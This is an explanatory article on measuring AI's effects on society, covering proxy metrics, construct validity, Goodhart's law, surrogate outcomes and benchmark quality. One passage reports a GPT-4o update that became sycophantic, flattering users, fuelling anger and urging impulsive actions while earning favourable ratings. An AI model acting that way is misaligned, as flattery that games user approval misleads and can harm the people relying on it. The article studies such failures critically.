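# Measuring AI's effects on society: continuous evaluation and the limits of proxy metrics

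## What it means to measure AI's effects on society

Measuring AI's effects on society means finding out whether people, institutions and whole populations fare better or worse because AI systems are in use. The work draws on computer science, where researchers test what a model can do, and on fields such as economics and education research, where they have long studied how policies and products affect the people who receive them. Demand for it grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and general-purpose AI spread into homework, office work and private life. Most of the numbers that companies and governments hold about AI still cover narrower things, such as test scores, user ratings, how many people use a product and how many incidents are reported.

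AI can raise pupils' scores on practice problems while harming their learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared high-school pupils who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot tutor against schoolmates who had only books and notes. The chatbot group scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on the later exam, which they took without the chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that these pupils did not think they had learned any less. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that the effects "move in opposite directions depending on what you measure".

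The school cares about learning, which nobody can observe directly. Learning is a construct, something one wants to know about but has to infer. The practice score is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The pupils' own opinion of how they did and the exam score are also proxies, but the exam score is a much better one because the pupils sat the exam alone. The pupils with books and notes supply the baseline, meaning the level of an outcome before AI arrived or where people do not use it. Without them, the school would have seen only high practice scores.

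Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand maths problems with an answer key. Evaluation is the broader term for any systematic assessment of an AI system or its effects, before or after release. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical evaluation into choosing a target, turning it into something observable, measuring it and judging the result. Every step involves value judgements, since somebody has to decide which harm matters, what counts as a sign of it and how much is too much.

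### Why safety decisions depend on measurement

Companies decide whether to release a model, and regulators decide whether to restrict one, based on the evidence they have. An effect that nobody has measured is not part of that evidence, so it cannot influence their decisions, however large it is.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's pre-launch metrics missed a harmful change in a model's behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The automated tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy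 and relied on the favourable results. By 28 April it was rolling the update back.

OpenAI caught that problem within days because signs of it appeared almost immediately in early usage and user feedback. Pupils who learn less without noticing give no such signal. The testers' hunch was also better evidence than the ratings, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

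Legal thresholds also rest on proxies, and cruder ones. The European Union's AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it defines broadly to include actual or foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The test for placing a model in that category is much narrower. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with tools such as benchmarks, and the law presumes a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, includes a proposal to identify these models by combining their scores on many benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. Neither operation counts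 nor benchmark scores measure harm to public health, but the Act leaves some room for other evidence because the Commission can also designate a model on the basis of equivalent impact.

California's law on the most advanced models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving conduct such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon. This is a reasonable definition of a catastrophe, but it excludes harm that is spread thinly over millions of users and involves no single incident.

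Laws sometimes leave out a harm because it is hard to measure. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. When advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose workshop talk appears in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). At the same workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research agreed that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what is most important.

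Sometimes outsiders cannot tell what evidence led to a decision. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control order that led the AI company Anthropic to take down two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department then evaluated "diversion risks", roughly the risk of a model ending up in the wrong hands, and let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, as Chatham House recounted in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The law and policy site Just Security noted that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic described the flaws at issue as minor and common to other models. The order may have been based on a sound assessment, but nobody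 outside can check.

### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort evaluations into three levels by what they cover. Capability evaluation covers the AI system by itself: its outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens to people when they use the system, and systemic impact evaluation covers the institutions, economy and population around them.

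The running example is misinformation. At the capability level, evaluators can count how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether anyone believes the errors depends on who is reading and whether the app labels AI content clearly, so evaluators need to study actual people. At the systemic level, whether public trust in the media then suffers depends on things like fact-checking institutions and news-sharing norms, which studies of individual users would not cover. Evaluators can work on all the levels at once, and can start on the systemic one before release by looking at comparable technologies.

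A system can do fine at one level and badly at the next. The maths trial is a clear example because it tested two chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4. The second chatbot gave hints instead of answers and worked from solutions that teachers had supplied, and its users did about as well on the exam as the pupils with no AI. Any benchmark of GPT-4 gives both tutors the same score, so it can't be used to predict which one will leave pupils worse off.

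*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect on a whole population, using ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS. The study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that involve reading a graph and manipulating it on screen, which are much harder to give to a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or about 27% over eleven quarters. The drop was 31% in high school, and there was no detectable change in fifth grade. No such gap appeared in placement tests that students took under supervision.

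The researchers then looked at what students remembered. On supervised questions that the platform assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. For a student with a 60% chance of getting a question right, that is a drop to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds calculated the same way rose by 85%. More than 400 American colleges use this placement test to decide who can start college algebra, so a college that relied on the unsupervised scores would wrongly think its new students were getting better at word problems.

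The size of the memory effect is very uncertain. The estimate rests on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Nobody observed the students using AI. The researchers consider the reversal between supervised and unsupervised tests inconsistent with any alternative explanation based on the curriculum, the platform or the mix of students. That seems a bit strong, because weaker reading in newer cohorts could pull the supervised scores down while chatbots pushed the unsupervised ones up. Still, the direction matches the randomised trial, and the study covers far more students over far more time than a trial can.

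Evidence of this kind is scarce. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations of generative AI that existed in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability level and few at the other two levels. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues made much the same complaint two years later in *Reality Check* (2025).

### What "continuous" and "comprehensive" mean

Continuous evaluation is evaluation repeated on a schedule, and it need not cover every conversation. It is repeated because models, users and uses all change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Over a similar period, many more people began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI fully recognised only after the sycophancy episode. A launch-day result therefore doesn't cover later versions of the model or the new ways people use it.

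Slow effects are another reason to measure repeatedly. A 2.8% fall in study time over one quarter looks like noise. Showing that it isn't takes several quarters of data, plus several years of data from before ChatGPT as a baseline. Repetition costs money, and developers who see the same test often enough start building towards it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once it becomes the basis for selecting or rewarding people or systems.

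Comprehensive evaluation covers all three levels, benefits as well as harms, and people who do not use AI as well as people who do. Some studies of students have found benefits to set against the maths results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without, and then tested all of them unaided. The AI group scored higher, and part of the gain remained a week later. It lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it do the writing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools, had an even more favourable result. An AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors on every learning outcome measured, though a human tutor reviewed each message it drafted.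 Whether AI helps students learn therefore depends on how the tool works and what the student does with it, and an evaluation that looked only for harms or only for benefits would be misleading.

Measuring AI's effects on society includes studying people who don't use AI, because one person's AI use can affect others. These effects are called spillovers. For example, a student who has never used a chatbot and takes an unsupervised test honestly will look weaker next to classmates who had help, and chatbot logs will have no record of that student.

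Evaluation will never cover everything, so "comprehensive" is better read as a list of areas to examine than as a promise of full coverage. Weidinger and colleagues point out that evaluators don't anticipate some failures, that welfare is hard to define, and that collecting data on sensitive traits can itself put people at risk.

A single test at release is neither continuous nor comprehensive. The model has few or no users at that point, so its effects on schools or the labour market do not exist yet. Evaluators can examine its capabilities, run some small studies with volunteers and forecast the rest. An early test is useful because the developer can still change course, but it is hard to decide how far to act on such limited evidence.

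Schwartz and colleagues match methods to the effects they can reach. Benchmarking gets only as far as a system's immediate outputs, while programme evaluation, the sort of study social scientists do of a school reform, can get at long-term and society-wide change. A similar matching for the main kinds of evidence about AI, using the three levels, looks like this:

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Level it can reach |
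|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke failures, without ordinary users | Capability |
| Experiments with people | Comparisons of people with and without AI | Human interaction; systemic impact only where whole schools, firms or towns take part |
| Usage records | Logs of conversations and tasks, held by the company that runs the system | Human interaction, but seldom how users fare afterwards |
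| Surveys and statistics | Data on whole populations, including people who do not use AI | Systemic impact, if there is a baseline |
| Incident reports | Individual cases of harm that someone noticed and filed | Human interaction and systemic impact, as single cases rather than rates |

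## Why a proxy comes apart from what it stands for

Benchmark scores, usage logs, survey answers and incident counts are all proxies. A proxy can be a poor measure from the day somebody picks it, before anyone has tried to raise the score. Gaming also happens, and people who distrust metrics usually worry about it.

### Health spending in place of health need

Many large US health systems use software to help choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm, which used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctors helped decide.

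The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Need can't be measured directly, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs for the following year, since insurers already record costs. Sick people do cost more on average, and the predictions were good. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a lecture for economics students, reproduces the study's figures. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so a check of the algorithm against its own target would have shown almost no racial bias.

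The bias showed up at the 97th percentile, where Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Spending depends on how ill people are and whether they get treatment, and Black patients got less treatment. They cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An algorithm that accurately predicts costs will therefore underrate Black patients' illness, and making it more accurate would not fix this.

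To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer cutoff. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation counts chronic illnesses, which is also a proxy for need, because two patients with three illnesses each may differ greatly in how sick they are. But blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests all showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the illness count alone.

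The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. The original score was biased because the developers had chosen the wrong target for a good predictor, not because anyone had gamed it.

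### Checking what a number measures

Social scientists would say the spending score had poor construct validity, meaning it was a poor measure of the concept, or construct, it stood for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. Once people say "risk" when they mean "predicted cost", they stop looking for differences between the two.

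Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, which researchers build up from seven kinds of evidence. The spending score does well on only one of them:

| Kind of validity | What to check | The spending score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Yes, since expensive patients are usually sick |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Spending also reflects access to care |
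| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Medical tests showed sicker Black patients at the same score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | It varied with race in a way that illness doesn't explain |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | Equal scores went with unequal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know about the construct? | Known racial gaps in health were missing |
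| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients missed out on extra care |

Some of these rows overlap, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity isn't always clear. Still, the list helps guard against relying on a single check. Convergent validity is the easiest one to be misled by. Some American tools for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so their scores would probably agree with each other. A judge would learn nothing from that agreement about false arrests or crimes that never led to an arrest.

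A measure should also be repeatable, a property social scientists call reliability. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher who got 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. He almost certainly didn't improve that much in a year. Reliability isn't enough, though, because a score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing.

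Generative AI makes all this harder, because the constructs are often vaguer than medical need and people disagree about what they mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating such systems is a social science measurement problem. They split the work into four levels, and their running example is text that demeans social groups:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning".
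2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the idea to things one can observe. It might name particular groups and list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the tools for finding those patterns, such as instructions for human annotators or an automatic classifier.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only loosely and leave crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, so the scores mix different people's definitions. Mathematics benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind and FrontierMath with contributions to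 research in mind, yet both are treated as tests of mathematical reasoning.

Writing the definition down also lets people who don't build AI join the argument. A disabled person may have no opinion on classifier design but can point out that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Similarly, a written definition of wellbeing would let a psychologist, a parent and a product manager discuss how to measure whether chatbots are good for it, since each may define it differently.

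Some engineers reply that current evaluations are flawed but kind of work. Wallach and colleagues answer that this stops being good enough as companies deploy AI in more real settings. Their argument is from principle, and a trial showing that evaluators who follow their framework make better decisions would strengthen it. The practice hasn't caught on widely, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation.

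### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Even a valid proxy can break under Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the effect in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind this:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets very tall players who are often not the best ones.
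- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so it stops being a guide to storm damage.
- Causal: somebody moves the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the scores without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own respond to the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

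These versions often occur together. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which did well with users by flattering them, was probably an example of the causal version, since flattery can raise approval without improving the answers. When a developer trains a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, that is closer to the adversarial version.

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Better statistics can partly correct regressional failures, which *Embedded Agency* describes as seemingly the easiest to beat. They do little about extremal failures, where the data come from the wrong range and the proxy can fail with hardly any warning. Causal failures call for an experiment that measures the goal itself. For adversarial failures, evaluators may have to keep changing the measure or hide parts of it.

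### What selection costs, in numbers

Regressional Goodhart is harmful even though noise raises a score as often as it lowers it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate versions of a chatbot, each with a true value V to its users. The company can't see V, only a proxy, U = V + e, where e is measurement error. V and e are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

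The highest of 1,000 draws from that bell curve is about 3.2 on average, which is the true value the company would get if it could choose on V directly. U combines two sources of variation, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the best proxy score is about 4.6 on average. Only half of the variation in U comes from V, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, or about 2.3.

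The winner is thus only half as good as its score suggests, and the company gets nearly a third less value than it could have had. A statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can correct the exaggeration by halving every score, but the same version would still rank first. To choose a better version, the company needs a better proxy. Averaging four measures with independent errors would raise the winner's expected value to about 2.9. Averaging four measures that share an error, such as overrating confident answers, would bring little improvement.

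In this example, searching harder still benefits the company and its users. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the winner's expected true value would rise from 2.3 to about 3.4. Its proxy score would rise by twice as much, so the gap between the two would grow.

That reassuring result depends on the errors following a normal bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has "heavy tails", huge values turn up regularly, and the best proxy score out of 1,000 is typically in the hundreds. A score that high almost always comes from one enormous error. The winner's expected true value is about 0, the same as for a version picked at random, and searching through a million candidates would not raise it.

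El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing too hard on the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that, in general, which one applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between metric and goal.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a metric will work when it is used to select for high scores. A rating system can agree with expert judgement on nearly every answer and still fail badly if a few answers get very high ratings for reasons unrelated to quality. Time spent with a chatbot could have the same weakness as a metric. Someone who uses one for twelve hours a day may love the product or may be in trouble, but raises the average either way.

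### When the proxy leaves out something people value

More data can reduce random noise, but it won't help when the proxy leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several goods that people value, all subject to a shared limit such as time or attention. A designer gives a powerful optimiser a proxy that contains only some of the goods, and the optimiser then raises the proxy as far as it can.

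If a proxy omits a good, the optimiser will trade away any amount of that good for the smallest gain in one the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this process eventually pushes true value below any given level, regardless of where the world starts or which goods the designer chose to include.

Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to divide between making a chatbot pleasant to use (a) and looking after its users' long-run wellbeing (b), so a + b = 10. The true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of effort on either goal adds less than the last. The company's dashboard shows only ln a.

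| Effort (a, b) | Proxy: ln a | True value: ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5, 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Going from (1, 9) to (5, 5) raises both columns, so an evaluator who checked the proxy during that period would have found that it tracked true value closely. After (5, 5) the columns diverge. The move from (9, 1) to (9.9, 0.1) raises the proxy by less than 0.1 and lowers true value by more than 2 points. On the dashboard, this would look like a mature product with small, steady improvements.

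The theorem's main condition is, loosely, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns like those in the example tend to satisfy this condition. At least one omitted good must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If the true value were simply a + b, the company could put everything into a and lose nothing. If it were √a + √b, neglecting b completely would lower the value from 4.47 to 3.16, a real but limited loss.

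Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designers leave wellbeing out of the proxy, along with the diversity of the content. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops. The same happens whichever two goods the designers put in the proxy.

Real companies revise their targets, and unhappy users leave, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular product will end in ruin. It does provide a formal argument for continuous evaluation. In the model, true value improves if a person keeps updating the proxy to include whichever goods matter most at that moment. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. At (9, 1) in the example, a little more b is worth nine times as much as a little more a, so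 the company should switch its effort to b, but it will only know this if somebody is measuring b.

Another option in the model is to hold every omitted good fixed while the optimiser works on the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede this is hard in practice, because the list of things people value is long and partly unknown. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

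### Surrogates and the CAST heart trial

Many of the effects people care about take years to appear. Researchers who can't wait use a surrogate, an early outcome that predicts a later one. Cancer trials often track tumour size for this reason, although patients' goal is to live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a proxy can fail. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered a first phase in which doctors looked for a drug that worked on them. The 1,727 patients whose extra beats subsided went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo.

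The surrogate had therefore improved in every patient before the comparison began. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

Extra heartbeats predicted death in patients who took no drug for them, but that didn't mean removing the beats would prevent deaths. The beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, or the drugs may have done harm in a way that heartbeat recordings didn't capture; the investigators couldn't say which. Without the placebo group, they might not have noticed anything wrong, since some deaths are expected after heart attacks and the recordings looked excellent.

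*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST's result too broadly, to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study. A link between drug, surrogate and death in one group of patients may not hold in another.

### When short-term outcomes can predict long-term ones

CAST doesn't make surrogates useless. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper that first circulated in 2019, combine several early outcomes into a forecast of a later one and spell out when the forecast is right. Call the long-term outcome Y, the set of short-term outcomes S and a person's background characteristics X. The surrogate index is

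h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-term outcome among people with short-term results s and background x.

To estimate an effect this way, researchers use an older dataset that contains Y to fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. They then apply the model to everyone in a newer experiment, where Y hasn't happened yet, and compare the average prediction for treated and untreated people. Suppose that in the older data each extra point in maths goes with a 2-point higher graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 1-point higher rate. If smaller classes raise maths by 3 points and reading by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points.

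Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in 1980s California, for which they had nine years of results. They treated Riverside as the new experiment, hiding its later outcomes, and used three other places, including Los Angeles, as the older data. Over the nine years, the programme raised quarterly employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With only the first six quarters of outcomes from Riverside, the surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect of those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded.

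This result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because all the places were in the same state and ran versions of the same programme. With one quarter of data instead of six, the index gave only 1.1 points, and a researcher without the nine-year results could not have known that one quarter was too few. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices already checked against long-term results, so that later studies can reuse one that works.

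The method has also done well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on a little more than a month of data matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Yet companies still use plain short-term numbers. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry practice, describes an "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. The figure of 11.7 points in Riverside came from similar reasoning.

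The surrogate index relies on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that treatment in the experiment be random, or as good as random after adjusting for X. Surrogacy requires that, among people with the same S and X, treatment gives no further information about Y, so the short-term outcomes must capture the whole effect. Comparability requires that the link from S and X to Y be the same in the old data and the new experiment. The two datasets alone can't show whether all three assumptions hold. If surrogacy fails and Y has no natural upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines what happens when there is also unobserved confounding, where hidden factors affect several of the variables at once.

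Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how a surrogate can fail. Clicks on informative adverts predict purchases, so an analyst might use clicks to judge a new advert. If the new advert is clickbait, people click without buying, and the analyst overestimates its effect on sales. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the shop's website, reduces this error.

Like the clickbait advert, AI gives people a new way to produce the surrogate. Before chatbots, a pupil who did well on practice problems had usually worked through them, so practice scores predicted exam scores reasonably well. In the maths trial by Bastani and colleagues, the plain chatbot lowered exam results. An index built on the older scores would have predicted a benefit, because it would not have accounted for the chatbot doing the pupils' work.

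Comparability is also doubtful for anything that depends on the wider economy. Past data can show how writing skill related to earnings among people who started work in 2010, but the relationship may be different when employers have software that writes. There is also no library of tested indexes to borrow from yet, because nobody can check an index against outcomes that haven't happened. A nine-year follow-up of ChatGPT's first users would finish in late 2031, and by then the models those people started with will be long out of date.

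### What measurement of AI is likely to miss

The most predictable weakness of a proxy is that it omits some goods. According to the theory, an omitted good is at risk when it is hard to measure and competes with something a company does measure. For example, if students finish homework faster with a tutor, they spend less time struggling with problems, so their persistence is at risk. Goods that rise together with the measured one are fairly safe. An evaluator can therefore look at what a company rewards and ask what its users are giving up to provide it.

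A test that ends too early will miss delayed effects. *Evaluating for the long term* defines the short run as 7 days or the length of a typical experiment. The Riverside programme looked almost twice as good after six quarters as it did over nine years, and six quarters is far longer than most product tests. First-week results may also understate the value of a tool that takes months to learn.

Even a controlled comparison can mislead if AI also affects people who don't use it. Suppose half of job applicants use AI and the number of interviews is fixed. If AI raises its users' chance of an interview by 2 percentage points, it lowers the other applicants' chance by 2 points. A study comparing the groups would find a 4-point advantage for AI, although applicants as a whole gained nothing.

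Averages hide rare, severe harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including even one case, and one case would barely change the average satisfaction score. Among 500 million users, there would be about 5,000 cases.

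## Tests of models before release

Nearly all the evidence about a model before its release comes from running it on prepared inputs and grading its outputs. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, is a set of grade-school maths word problems. An evaluator gives each problem to the model, a script extracts the final number from each reply, and the score is the share of replies whose number matches the answer key. Other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, or have a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, grade longer replies against written instructions.

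A benchmark score describes how one model did on a particular set of questions under particular conditions. For the score to be a guide to real-world use, the questions have to resemble what people will ask. The model also has to reach its answers through the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and not because the questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The grading has to be right, and the model has to behave in the test as it would in the finished product. Even then, the outcome depends on what people do with the answers, which is why two maths tutors both built on GPT-4 could have such different effects on pupils.

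Safety results can depend heavily on test conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It also argues that testing a model on its own misjudges how safe it will be as an agent, running inside software ("scaffolding") that lets it act over many steps.

### How good the benchmarks are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks,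 its scoring and the evidence behind its claims.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 80% of 200 questions right and another gets 83%. With so few questions, the first score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the 3-point lead may well be luck. Comparing the two models question by question could narrow the margin of error.

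The problems with validity start with the definitions. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their questions from data chosen for convenience. Such data can mislead. For example, maths exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from one wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

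In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, though less clearly a valid test of "logical reasoning". But models do significantly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, so contamination has probably inflated the scores.

The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it misses many of the tests that AI companies build for themselves. Its percentages are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

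Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, the models that do well on one should do well on the other. This mostly held for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, though reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Agreement among safety benchmarks was often weak. Those with labels such as "refusal" or "bias" ranked the models quite differently, and some pairs ranked them in roughly opposite orders.

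Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between them better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks scored by an LLM judge tended to agree with one another whatever they were meant to measure.

A popular bias test called BBQ is the most worrying example. In one of its questions, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't separate the two. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had mainly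 got better at reasoning.

"Safety" covers many different things, and a model can be good at one and poor at another, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made. But a buyer can't tell from a single safety score which aspects of safety it reflects.

### What developers test and report

Developers also choose which tests to run and publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced or helped produce the rest. The study covers seven dimensions: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

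Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 for its detail on each dimension. A report got 0 for not mentioning the dimension, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

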